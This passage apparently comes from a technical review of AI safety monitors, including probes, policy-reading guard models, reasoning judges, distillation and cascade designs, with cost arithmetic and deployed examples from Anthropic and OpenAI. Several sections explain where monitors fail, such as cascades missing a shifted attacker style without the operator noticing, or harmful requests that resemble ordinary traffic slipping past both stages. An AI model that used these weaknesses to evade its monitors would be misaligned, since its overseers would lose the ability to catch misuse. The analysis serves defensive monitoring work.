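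On 24 tasks, rules with about four features each averaged 80.5% accuracy, compared with 81.7% for a probe that used all 16,000 features of an SAE. But the rules had the advantage of using every layer and token, while the SAE probe used one layer and the last token. With the same restriction, the rules were 7.6 points less accurate than the SAE probe. Running 1,000 of these monitors at once reduced the language model's throughput by 2–3%.

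### When probes beat larger language models

Oldfield and colleagues found that a linear probe with 5,377 parameters had an F1 score of 86.9 on WildGuardMix, and their fifth-degree probe scored 88.5. GPT-4o mini scored 86.6, Claude 3 Haiku 83.2 and o3-mini 82.0. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, scored 76.9.

The comparison favoured the probes, partly because the general language models were older. The probes had also trained on tens of thousands of prompts from the same dataset, so they had learned its standard for what counts as harmful. The language models received only a short description of unsafe requests, which the researchers had not optimised.

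The probes' advantage didn't carry over to data labelled by different standards. On ToxicChat, a set of real requests to a chatbot, the linear probe's F1 fell to 46.3 and the five-degree probe's to 57.7. Both still detected about 80% of the toxic prompts, but most of their alarms were false. This is partly because only about 7% of the prompts were toxic, but Oldfield and colleagues mainly blame the difference in labelling. For example, the probes flagged "Show me some bikini wallpapers", which ToxicChat labels as harmless.

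OpenAI tested both versions of its policy-reading model, gpt-oss-safeguard, on ToxicChat with a short handwritten policy. They had F1 scores of 79.3 and 79.9, according to *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). On an older OpenAI moderation dataset, both scored 82.9, while Oldfield and colleagues' probes scored between 66 and 69. The monitors differ in much more than access to a policy, so these comparisons can't show how much reading a policy improved the scores.

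### When the policy changes

Putting a policy in the prompt helps only if the monitor has learned to use it. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AdaGuard* with records of AI agents' actions, where the same action could break one policy and comply with another. For example, an agent that tries and fails to delete a file breaks a rule against attempting deletions but not a rule against completing them.

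The researchers gave each monitor the policy that applied to the case. Qwen3Guard, which was trained on fixed categories of harm, detected 27% of violations in their own test set, AdaptiveSafety, and 2% in another, DynaBench. They then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on about 11,000 examples with policies of 1 to 100 rules to make a new monitor, AdaGuard. In some of these examples they changed the policy but kept the agent's actions the same, and in others they did the reverse. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would give about 50.

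| Monitor | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, fixed categories | 59.0 | 51.6 |
| DynaGuard 4B, trained on varied policies | 67.3 | 74.2 |
| DynaGuard 8B, trained on varied policies | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| AdaGuard 4B, trained on varied policies | 89.3 | 71.8 |

Training with varied policies clearly helped. However, AdaGuard led on AdaptiveSafety, which came from the same source as its training data, but not on DynaBench. Even monitors that read a policy may therefore work best with policies similar to those they were trained on.

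Ordinary benchmarks can easily miss this weakness. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that developers trained and tested the Llama Guard models within a single set of categories. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests image monitors more strictly, using pairs of cases with the same image but different policies and opposite correct verdicts. A monitor must get both cases right, so one that ignores the policy fails every pair because it gives the same verdict twice.

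OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard with several policies at once and counted a case as correct only if the model labelled it correctly under every policy. The larger version got 46.3% of cases right, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from and 43.2% for GPT-5 with thinking. Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool, got 52.2%. This scoring is strict, since a monitor that labels cases correctly 86% of the time under each of five policies, with independent errors, would get only 47% of cases fully right.

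OpenAI can change Safety Reasoner's policy without retraining, so it often launches a model with strict rules and a large amount of computation for Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the rules as it learns more about the risks.

OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, though it gives no figures. It suggests training a dedicated classifier for more complex risks, but recommends policy-reading models when the subject is highly nuanced, the risk changes quickly or examples are scarce. The supply of labels and the stability of the policy may therefore matter more than the difficulty of the subject.

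### Whether written reasoning improves detection

A monitor can read a policy without writing a long analysis. *Jev-Guard* (2026) presents a model that finds the relevant rules in a tree of policies and then classifies the case under them. Its classifications were 93.7% accurate and took 58 milliseconds on average, or 240 milliseconds including the search for the rules. When it reviewed agents' actions, it took 1.33 seconds per task, compared with 4.80 seconds for a fine-tuned language-model judge. The researchers observed no policy violations with either.

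Other designs keep some reasoning but shorten it. *LPG* (2026) compresses part of the reasoning into internal vectors, and *SingGuard* (2026) trains one monitor for both fast and slow use.

The evidence that longer reasoning makes monitors more accurate is mixed. As described earlier, a rubric improved the safety verdicts of two small Qwen3 judges more than thinking did, and reasoning helped one of Wong and colleagues' monitors but harmed another. gpt-oss-safeguard has low, medium and high reasoning settings, but OpenAI's technical report compares them only on a multilingual knowledge test, not on classification.

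Monitors can also benefit from reading the reasoning of the model they are checking. Guan and colleagues had monitors predict whether a Qwen3 model's answer would be harmful before the model wrote it. Text monitors that saw only the user's prompt performed at chance, with AUROCs of about 0.50. When they could also read the model's reasoning, they scored 0.67 and 0.65. They wrote no reasoning of their own, so this improvement came from the additional evidence. The best probe on activations from the model's reasoning scored 0.70, but the text monitors were better at distinguishing harmful from safe answers to the same prompt, scoring 0.71 and 0.80 against the probe's 0.60.

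A monitor's written reasoning can help people investigate its verdicts, but it isn't always reliable. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning may contain invented content, including statements that don't reflect the policy the model received. Feng and colleagues rewarded AdaGuard for identifying the right violations in the right format but didn't check whether its explanations were true.

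## What each approach costs, and when training a predictor pays

Most of the work for a fixed predictor comes before its first use, when developers obtain labelled examples and train on them, whereas most of the work in per-query inference is repeated for each case. Training a predictor is therefore worthwhile only if it handles enough cases before a shift in the data or a new policy makes it out of date.

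Delay is different because it can't be spread over many cases. If a monitor has to approve each response before the user sees it, a ten-second check delays every response by ten seconds, though the same delay would hardly matter in an overnight audit. Extra machines let an operator check more responses at once, but they hardly shorten a single check, because a language model writes its reasoning one token after another.

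### The break-even number of cases

Let $T$ be the one-off cost of building the predictor, including its labels, and let $c_{\text{fixed}}$ and $c_{\text{query}}$ be the costs per case of the two methods. For $N$ cases, the predictor costs $T + N c_{\text{fixed}}$ and per-query inference costs $N c_{\text{query}}$. The two are equal when

$$N = \frac{T}{c_{\text{query}} - c_{\text{fixed}}}.$$

Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, give timings for both methods on the same problems. In the largest, they fitted a model of decision-making to each of 15,000 people who had taken an online psychological test. Training an estimator took 85 minutes, including simulations and checks, and the estimator then processed all 15,000 people in about a minute. By their estimate, MCMC sampling would have taken 11,594 minutes, or about 46 seconds per person. The break-even number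 is therefore

$$N = \frac{85 \times 60}{46.4 - 0.004} \approx 110.$$

The estimator saves about eight days of computation across all 15,000 people. The same calculation gives 12, 23 and 35 cases for the other three problems. The formula does not account for the estimator's somewhat lower accuracy.

These thresholds are low partly because a simulator supplied the training data, so nobody had to label anything. Human labelling can take a long time. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) needed about 800 hours of human work to label 1,019 records of AI agents operating computers, or 47 minutes per record.

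If developers use the slow method to label $m$ training cases, and the rest of the training costs $T_0$, then

$$N = \frac{T_0 + m\,c_{\text{query}}}{c_{\text{query}} - c_{\text{fixed}}} > m.$$

The predictor must then replace more slow verdicts than its training used.

### Retraining after a shift or a new policy

Suppose that developers retrain the predictor after every $R$ cases, at a cost of $T_r$ each time. This adds an average of $T_r/R$ to the cost of each case, so the threshold becomes

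$$N = \frac{T}{c_{\text{query}} - c_{\text{fixed}} - T_r/R}.$$

The table applies this formula to the decision-making example, assuming that every retraining takes another 85 minutes.

| Retraining | Break-even number of cases |
|---|---|
| Never | 110 |
| Every 1,000 cases | 124 |
| Every 200 cases | 244 |
| Every 120 cases | About 1,300 |
| Every 100 cases | Never breaks even |

Occasional retraining raises the threshold only slightly, but the threshold rises steeply as the interval between retrainings shortens towards 110 cases. Updating the existing predictor may take less compute than training a new one. If each update took a tenth of the original compute, updating every 200 cases would raise the threshold only to 116. However, Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner found that such updates can ruin a predictor's answers on earlier data.

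A reasoning judge needs no retraining for a new policy, but its existing verdicts still reflect the old policy. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) point out in *Codifying the Judge* that revising a single criterion requires rerunning the judge on the whole dataset. The break-even formula also applies to this backlog, with $T_r$ in place of $T$. Retraining a predictor may be cheaper if a company has to re-judge a large archive after each change, but a monitor that handles only new traffic has no backlog.

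### Measured costs of reward models

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, trained a fast and a reasoning reward model at the chip company NVIDIA on the same kind of data. Each example contained a prompt, a response, a principle such as "clarity of expression", and a label for whether the response satisfied the principle. Both models computed the reward as

$$r = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No}).$$

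The fast model did this in a single pass, while the other reasoned first.

| | Fast model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | Under 0.1 seconds | Over 10 seconds |
| Training, in hours on a machine with eight H100 processors | 24 | 512 |
| RM-Bench | 83.6 | 86.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.3 | 81.4 |
| PrincipleBench | 91.6 | 83.8 |

The paper describes the reasoning model as about 100 times slower in both training and use. This matches the times per task, but the training figures differ by a factor of only 21. The base models also differed, with 70 billion parameters for the fast model and 32 billion for the reasoning model.

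There is no break-even point, because the fast model was cheaper both to train and to run. The choice therefore depends on which model is more accurate for the kind of judgement needed. The reasoning model did better on the first two benchmarks, which mainly test correctness, but worse on PrincipleBench, which also tests qualities such as clarity and avoiding repetition.

A policy change also takes less work with the fast model, because it reads the principle as part of its input and users can change the principle without retraining. The choice of principle does affect accuracy. When the researchers used "accuracy of information" for every question, the JudgeBench score fell from 76.3 to 70.9. They had earlier used "ethical compliance" for the benchmark's reasoning questions. That principle has no obvious connection with reasoning, so part of the higher score may come from choosing principles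 that suited the benchmark.

A judge that supplies rewards for training another model has to score every response the model writes. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of fast and reasoning judges, training the model used four machines with eight A100 processors each, and hosting the reasoning judge used four more. A full run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so the judge alone used about 3,840 processor-hours. With at least 1,024 responses per step, the judge scored more than 1.2 million responses.

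Training the judges took less computation. Based on the reported times, a fast judge took roughly 80 to 160 processor-hours to train, and a reasoning judge took roughly 800 to 1,500. A single policy run therefore used more computation to produce the reasoning judge's verdicts than it took to train that judge.

### Moving deliberation into training

Distillation moves the computation for slow judgement from use to training. Developers run a slow method on a set of cases, then train a fast predictor to reproduce its verdicts. Liu and colleagues' fast judges were trained this way to predict scores that a larger model had reached by reasoning.

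In AI safety, the idea goes back to iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They wanted to train AI systems on tasks too complex for a person to perform or evaluate directly. The method repeats four steps:

1. A human expert receives a question and breaks it into easier subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
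3. The expert combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to predict that final answer directly, without going through the subquestions.

Suppose the expert is asked where an object ends up after 64 applications of the same shuffle. The expert could ask the model where it is after 32, then where 32 more would take it. Once the model can answer questions about 32 applications in one pass, the expert needs only those two subquestions. Each round of training can double the number of applications the model handles directly. Without this training, the question would have to be broken down into 64 separate lookups.

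Game-playing systems such as AlphaZero also train a fast network on the results of a slow search, but their search has an external objective, winning. In iterated amplification, the only standard is how the expert divides questions and combines answers. As with a reasoning judge, training is therefore limited by the lack of a formula for checking answers.

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five artificial tasks, including finding the distance between two points in a network. A hand-written algorithm stood in for the expert, and a second model learned to imitate it. The main model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a question. The experiments don't show whether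 people can divide real problems this way.

The training questions must cover both the questions of interest and every kind of subquestion the expert might ask. The model that imitates the expert needs continual updates, because the main model's answers change as it learns.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) applies a similar idea to criticism. A weak model criticises a strong model's answers, and a frozen copy of the strong model reads the criticism and acts as the teacher. The strong model learns to behave like this teacher without seeing the criticism, so it doesn't need the critic after training. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) describes a partial version for judges, which compresses the written evaluation into a shorter sequence of internal vectors instead of removing it.

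### Turning written criteria into programs

Distillation can also produce ordinary computer code. Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 Python programs that score responses on ten criteria, such as logical coherence. For each dataset, they kept fewer than 20 programs and combined the programs' votes. Across five sets of response pairs, the programs chose the preferred response 78.1% of the time, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5 with thinking. The programs matched a 13-billion-parameter language model and ran 47 times as fast.

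Writing the programs for one dataset cost $7.21. Labelling 20,000 of its pairs with GPT-4 would have cost $363.97, or 1.8 cents per pair, so the programs are cheaper beyond about 400 pairs. This comparison excludes the cost of the 500 labelled pairs per dataset that the researchers set aside to calibrate and select programs.

The researchers then used the programs' verdicts to train a small scalar reward model. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, it was 92.2% accurate, compared with 97.2% for a model trained on GPT-4's labels. On RewardBench, it scored higher than the GPT-4-trained model (55.8% against 52.2%), but both results are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

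People can correct a program by editing it, without collecting labels or retraining. Adding lists, headings and similar formatting to a response initially changed 23.1% of the combined verdicts, and 13.7% after a coding agent removed the programs' bonuses for such features. The edit didn't fully solve the problem, since the formatted response won slightly more often than before (53.3% against 48.9%).

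For criteria that simple code can't capture, developers can have a language model write examples that follow or break a policy, then train a classifier on them. A new policy requires new examples and another training run, but little new human labelling.

### Cases the teacher never labelled

A distilled predictor can lose much of its teacher's accuracy if its training cases cover too little. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. Their system, Weaver, combines 33 reward models and language-model judges, weighting each by its estimated accuracy. It estimates accuracy mainly from patterns of agreement between them. The researchers then trained a single 400-million-parameter verifier to predict Weaver's combined score. Most of the 33 models are many times larger than this verifier.

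For 100 candidate answers to a question, the computation fell by 97%, from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations), although the paper gives the saving as 99.97%. The figures roughly agree if the totals include generating the answers and the 99.97% refers only to checking them, since the small verifier added 0.57% to the computation needed to generate the answers.

The table shows how often each method selected a correct answer, in per cent. The three middle columns are for the small verifier trained on different shares of each benchmark.

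| Benchmark | First answer, no verifier | 5% | 20% | 80% | Full Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.0 | 78.4 | 83.9 | 91.4 | 93.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.9 | 42.6 | 52.7 | 71.8 | 73.2 |
| MMLU College | 82.6 | 83.5 | 87.6 | 93.1 | 94.9 |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9 | 69.2 | 76.8 | 87.8 | 90.2 |

When trained on 80% of a benchmark, the small verifier almost matched its teacher. With 5%, it was hardly better than taking the first answer, and on two benchmarks it was slightly worse. The test questions came from the same benchmarks, so even the good results don't show how the verifier would handle a new subject. By the break-even formula, labelling 80% of a benchmark with the full system saves nothing unless many more questions of the same kind follow.

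### Errors the fast copy inherits

Like Covert and colleagues' explainers, a distilled judge can learn systematic errors from its labels. Sun and colleagues faced this problem when they distilled judges of computer-using agents. For all 27 judges they tested, the most common mistake was accepting an incomplete task as a success.

Judging all 1,019 records once cost about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5. At those prices, a million verdicts would cost roughly $98,000 and $44,000. The researchers therefore trained two cheaper models, with 9 and 35 billion parameters, on nearly 100,000 examples of other judges' reasoning and verdicts, drawn from a pool of about 322,000 verdicts. If each verdict in that pool cost as much as one the cheaper models replace, the models would have to give about 330,000 verdicts just to recover the cost of the pool. One of Liu and colleagues' training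 runs would need several times that many.

To avoid passing on one judge's bias, Sun and colleagues used several strong judges and kept only the records on which almost all the judges agreed, about 85% of the total. This filter removes many mistakes made by individual judges, but it can't remove a mistake that all of them make. It also leaves out the disputed cases, from which the fast model might have learned the most.

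The two models cost 30 to 60 times less to run than the leading judges. On a set of difficult records, their average accuracy over successful and failed attempts was 61.9% and 64.3%, compared with 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 50% for chance. They recognised 58% and 60% of the failed attempts, while Opus recognised 70% and no other open-weight model recognised more than 44%. A second stage of training targeted false successes, so the improvement over other open models may not come from distillation alone.

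## Sending only some cases to the expensive method

Developers who can't accept the errors of a distilled model can keep the slow method and run it on only part of the traffic. In a cascade, a fast method judges every case and passes some to the slow one. The idea is older than language models. As Kramár and colleagues recount, Viola and Jones showed in 2001 that a simple first layer in an object detector could reject the vast majority of negative examples, leaving the heavier computation for the ambiguous ones.

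### The arithmetic of a cascade

Let $c_1$ be the cost per case of the cheap method, $c_2$ the cost of the expensive one, and $e$ the share of cases passed on. The expected cost per case is

$$c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

If the first method uses $c_1$ of compute on every case and the expensive method uses $100c_1$ on 2% of them, the average is $3c_1$ per case, compared with $100c_1$ if every case went straight to the expensive method.

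Suppose a company monitors a million cases, of which 1,000 are harmful. The first stage flags 95% of the harmful cases (its recall) and 2% of the harmless ones, so it passes on $950 + 19{,}980 = 20{,}930$ cases. The second stage flags 98% of the harmful cases it receives and 5% of the harmless ones. The table compares this cascade with three alternatives. Costs are in multiples of $c_1$, with $c_2 = 100c_1$.

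| Arrangement | Cases reaching the second stage | Harmful cases caught | False alarms | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second stage alone | 1,000,000 | 980 | 49,950 | 100 |
| Cascade | 20,930 | 931 | 999 | 3.1 |
| Cascade with a lower first threshold (99% recall, 10% false alarms) | 100,890 | 970 | 4,995 | 11.1 |
| Cascade after a shift (60% recall) | 20,580 | 588 | 999 | 3.1 |

The cascade catches 49 fewer harmful cases than the second stage alone, but it produces only a fiftieth of the false alarms, because a harmless case raises an alarm only if both stages flag it. This calculation assumes that the second stage makes errors at the same rate on the cases it receives as on all traffic. But the harmless cases that reach it are those that look suspicious, so its false-alarm rate on them is probably higher than 5%.

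In the last row, attackers have started using a style that was missing from the first stage's training data. Its recall falls to 60%, and the cascade catches 588 harmful cases instead of 931. A better second stage would hardly help, since even a perfect one could catch only the 600 harmful cases it receives.

The operator could easily overlook this failure because the number of cases passed on falls by less than 2%, and the drop in confirmed alarms looks just like a drop in attacks. One remedy is to also send a random sample of unflagged cases to the second stage, but after the shift only about one unflagged case in 2,450 is harmful. A sample of 10,000 would contain about four harmful cases, and the second stage would flag about 500 harmless ones along with them.

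A shift that raises the first stage's false-alarm rate is much easier to notice. If that rate rose from 2% to 10% with recall still at 95%, the second stage would receive nearly five times as many cases, and the average cost would rise from 3.1 to 11.1.

### A cascade that can check its own answers

Li and colleagues, whose timings for the decision-making model appear in the previous section, built a three-stage cascade for Bayesian inference in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*. After training an estimator on simulated data, they process each real dataset $y$ as follows:

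1. The estimator produces 2,000 draws from its approximate posterior. A program reduces the dataset to a few summary numbers and measures how far these lie from the training average, allowing for their usual variation. If the distance is below the 95th percentile of the training distances, the workflow accepts the draws.
2. If the dataset fails this outlier test, the workflow corrects the draws with importance weights, as in variational inference. It then computes a reliability score, $\hat k$, from the largest weights and accepts the reweighted draws if $\hat k \le 0.7$.
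3. If the score is too high, the workflow runs 2,048 short MCMC chains, starting from the estimator's draws, and accepts the result if the chains agree closely enough.

The reliability score measures how far the corrected answer depends on a few draws with huge weights. Suppose that the true posterior is a Gaussian with variance $v_p$ and the estimator returns a Gaussian with a smaller variance $v_q$. The exact value of the score is then

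$$k = 1 - \frac{v_q}{v_p}.$$

An estimator with half the correct variance gets 0.5 and passes, while one with a fifth of the correct variance gets 0.8 and fails. If the variance is too large, the weights can't exceed a fixed maximum, so importance sampling works better with answers that are too uncertain than with overconfident ones.

The table shows how many datasets the workflow accepted at each stage. The speed-up compares the workflow's time, including training the estimator, with the estimated time for running MCMC on every dataset.

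| Problem | Datasets | Outlier test | Importance sampling | MCMC | Unresolved | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 523 | 357 | 87 | 33 | Over 5 times |
| Binary regression | 10,000 | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 0 | 120 times |
| Perception in mice | 8,526 | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 29 | 60 times |
| Human decision-making | 15,000 | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 121 | 15 times |

A small share of difficult cases can take up most of the time. In the decision-making problem, only 4.5% of the datasets reached MCMC, but those took 526 of the 659 minutes.

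The smallest speed-up came on the extreme-value problem, where Li and colleagues deliberately simulated the datasets from a prior twice as wide as the one used in training. The outlier test sent 48% of these datasets on for more computation, which means that much of the shift increased computation instead of causing wrong answers. The binary regression datasets came from the training distribution, and the test sent on 4.8% of them, close to the 5% that its threshold is designed to flag.

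The outlier test uses only the dataset, so it can accept a poor answer when the dataset looks ordinary. Li and colleagues found such cases, and also found that the draws accepted at this stage were less accurate than those accepted later. They recommend running importance sampling on every dataset when accuracy matters most.

They can do this because the weights come from the model's own prior and likelihood, which make it possible to check each answer without a label. A safety monitor has no likelihood, so its second stage can only give another verdict. An operator could still borrow the outlier test, which needs only the training inputs, and send unusual cases to the second stage as well as suspicious ones. But a harmful request that resembled ordinary traffic would get through both checks.

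### Uncertainty and predicted benefit

In the worked example, the first stage passes on whatever looks harmful. A cascade can instead pass on the cases that the first stage is most likely to get wrong. McKenzie and colleagues did this with their probes for high-stakes conversations. They scored a batch of conversations with a probe, gave a language model a fixed number whose scores were closest to the middle of the batch, and averaged the two models' scores for those conversations.

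Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, object that a probe's uncertainty doesn't show whether the more expensive model, which they call the expert, would do any better. For a case $x$ with correct label $y$, they define the value of asking the expert as

$$v(x, y) = P_{\text{expert}}(y \mid x) - P_{\text{probe}}(y \mid x),$$

the increase in the probability given to the correct label.

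In one of their examples, a probe gave a radiology report a 5% chance of being high-stakes. The label was low-stakes, but the expert was almost certain the report was high-stakes, so $v = -0.95$. This was the 24th most uncertain case in a batch of 128, so a rule based on uncertainty with a 20% budget would have consulted the expert and made the verdict worse. In another example, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The probe was confident that the stakes were low and the expert correctly disagreed, so $v$ was about 1. The probe's confidence meant the case ranked only 100th for uncertainty, so the same rule would not have consulted the expert.

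For a new case, $v$ is unknown because it depends on the correct label. Pona and colleagues therefore trained a second probe to predict $v$ from the same activations, using labelled cases on which they had already run the expert. The cascade runs the expert whenever the predicted value exceeds a threshold, so it can route each case as it arrives, without waiting for a batch.

They tested the method on four of McKenzie and colleagues' datasets. With a 27-billion-parameter expert and a budget of 35% of cases, the method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the uncertainty rule. With a 1-billion-parameter expert that was worse than the probe on average, the method was 6.6 points more accurate than the rule. In that test, it sent only about 35% of cases to the expert even when the budget allowed 80%, whereas the uncertainty rule always used its full budget.

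These gains came from rather rough predictions. The rank correlation between predicted and actual value was only 0.33 for the strong expert and 0.57 for the weak one. Selecting cases by uncertainty also worked reasonably well in places. With the strong expert and a 20% budget, the cases selected this way from two of the four datasets had slightly higher average values than those selected by the new method. But selecting by uncertainty picked out only about 11% of the cases in those two datasets, compared with 35% in a dataset where the expert helped less.

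### What the guarantees cover

Pona and colleagues' calibration method can guarantee either a limit on expert calls or a minimum accuracy. To limit calls, the developer chooses a budget, such as 30% of cases, and an acceptable risk of exceeding it, such as 10%. The method then tries thresholds on held-out cases, from the strictest to the loosest. A threshold passes if a true call rate above 30% would be unlikely to produce so few calls. With about 555 held-out cases, as in their experiments, a passing threshold can send no more than about 27% of them to the expert. The method stops at the first threshold that fails, then picks the passing threshold that performs best on separate labelled data.

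The chosen threshold has at least a 90% chance of staying within the budget. In 500 random splits of the data, the full method exceeded a 30% budget in 3% of trials with the strong expert and 4% with the weak one.

The accuracy guarantee was harder to meet. Pona and colleagues set a minimum of 80% with the strong expert and again accepted a 10% risk of failure. Their method missed this minimum in 5.6% of trials, compared with 43.6% for a simpler method that treated the accuracy observed on the calibration data as the true accuracy. But their method used the expert on 45% of cases, compared with 21% for the simpler method, and could not certify any threshold in about a third of trials.

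Both guarantees assume that the calibration cases and the later cases are independent draws from the same distribution, so they don't hold after the distribution shifts or when attackers adapt to the monitor. A developer can renew the budget guarantee fairly easily, because counting expert calls on recent traffic requires no labels, but renewing the accuracy guarantee requires newly labelled cases.

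Accuracy is also a poor target for a monitor that looks for rare events. If only one case in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate. A guarantee of recall would be more useful, but it takes far more data. To show with 90% confidence that a cascade catches at least 95% of harmful cases, a developer would need to test it on at least 45 harmful cases and find that it missed none. At that rate of harm, finding 45 would mean labelling about 45,000 cases from ordinary traffic.

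### Deciding when a judge should reason

The same problem arises when a single model can judge with or without written reasoning. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two modes in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks of response pairs. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes made the verdicts worse.

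Their reading of individual cases suggests why. Reasoning improved verdicts when the judge had to check intermediate steps, was redundant when the better response was obvious, and made them worse when the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. The larger models also had less to gain, because they were already more accurate without reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues trained a router to choose the mode. It reads a numerical summary of the prompt and both responses, and it picks a mode before the judge starts. Unlike a cascade, this arrangement runs only one of the two methods on each case. If reasoning costs $\rho$ times as much as an immediate verdict and the router selects it for a share $e$ of cases, the average cost, in units of one immediate verdict, is

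$$1 + e(\rho - 1).$$

Distribution shift can make a router exceed or underuse such a budget even if it keeps choosing reasoning equally often. On WildGuardMix, one of the training datasets, reasoning took 3.4 times as much compute as an immediate verdict, so an average budget of 2 immediate verdicts per case allows reasoning on 42% of cases. On OffsetBias, the test dataset, the ratio was 4.7, so reasoning on the same share would use 2.5. On Magpie Ultra, another training dataset, the ratio was 11.2, so the budget allows reasoning on only 10% of cases. On OffsetBias, that share would use less than 1.4, leaving much of the budget unused.

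To prepare for such changes, Zhang and colleagues train the router for the worst case within a set of distributions close to the training data. In practice, their accuracy measure gives extra weight to examples the current router gets wrong, and their cost measure gives extra weight to expensive examples.

The two kinds of weighting were tested separately. When trained on WildGuardMix, the router that gave extra weight to expensive examples stayed within the budget on OffsetBias but was less accurate than the ordinary router. When trained on Magpie Ultra, all versions stayed within the budget, and the one that gave extra weight to its mistakes was the most accurate.

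In a larger test, they trained routers on 40,000 response pairs, half of them about mathematics or code. On data like the training data, the routers were at least as accurate as reasoning on every case, and often more accurate, with about half the compute. They can be more accurate because they skip reasoning in some of the cases where it makes the judgement worse.

The router also performed well on the three benchmarks, none of which it had trained on. With a budget of 4, it averaged 72.2%, 85.8% and 90.0% accuracy for the three model sizes, compared with 71.6%, 84.7% and 88.9% for the best of three earlier routing methods. The router also beat choosing the mode at random with the same share of reasoning.

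Despite these results, the method has no theoretical guarantee for cases unlike any in the training data. Every distribution in its worst-case set is a reweighting of the training examples, so the router trains for frequency shifts, in which familiar cases become more or less common. Zhang and colleagues also warn that allowing for very large shifts makes the router too cautious about using reasoning.

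### Two-stage classifiers at Anthropic

Anthropic uses cascades to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes several versions. Both stages are trained classifiers, so these cascades save computation without written reasoning. The table shows compute relative to the previous generation of classifiers, and its last column gives the share of production queries that each system refused.

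| System | Share reaching the larger classifier | Compute | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with separate input and output classifiers | No cascade | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 100% | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | About 10% | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then a larger classifier | About 5.5% | 3.5% | 0.050% |

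The cost formula fits these figures well. In the cascade of two classifiers, the small one used about a third as much compute as the large one. The expected compute per query is therefore $\tfrac{1}{3}c_2 + 0.1c_2 = 0.43c_2$. The small classifier accounts for 77% of this, as Cunningham and colleagues report, so a more efficient second stage could have reduced the total by at most 23%. They instead replaced the small classifier with a probe, which uses almost no compute, and the expected total fell to about $0.055c_2$. The formula predicts an eightfold saving, which is roughly what they measured.

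The cascade of two classifiers used 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier, but only part of that reduction came from the cascade. A factor of three came from a newer and better optimised large classifier.

Anthropic's research summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, puts the added compute of the final system at about 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers. It also explains that the first stage can raise many false alarms because a flagged exchange goes to the second stage instead of being refused straight away. In the final system, fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges sent to the second stage ended in a refusal.

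Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate, measured on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The cascade of two classifiers refused slightly less often, at 0.036%. Cunningham and colleagues define the rate as the share of all queries refused, which would include any that were really harmful, so the false-alarm rate may be somewhat lower.

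### Reasoning monitors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage misuse monitor. Fast classifiers first identify conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A safety reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard then decides which category of threat, if any, a response belongs to, and the system blocks high-risk responses.

The first stage therefore selects conversations by topic, and the reasoner decides whether they are harmful. This should make the first stage less likely to miss a cleverly worded request, but the reasoner then has to review many harmless conversations about the same topics.

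OpenAI runs more than one kind of topic classifier and passes a conversation on if any of them flags it. If two classifiers each had 90% recall and 2% false alarms, with independent errors, the combination would have 99% recall and about 4% false alarms. Combining classifiers that miss the same cases would raise recall much less.

For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the model's activations as it generates text. If they detect a possible problem, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check assesses whether the content is harmful. Only flagged responses are delayed. OpenAI also sometimes runs its internal Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so users don't wait for its result.

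Monitoring AI agents for unauthorised actions takes more computation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a cascade for the company's own training runs and tests. Activation classifiers check every token the model writes and pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each using more computation than the last. The investigators examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who must pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

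OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though it varies widely between workloads. This is far more than Anthropic's 1%, but the investigators have to follow long sequences of actions, while Anthropic's classifiers judge single exchanges for one kind of misuse.

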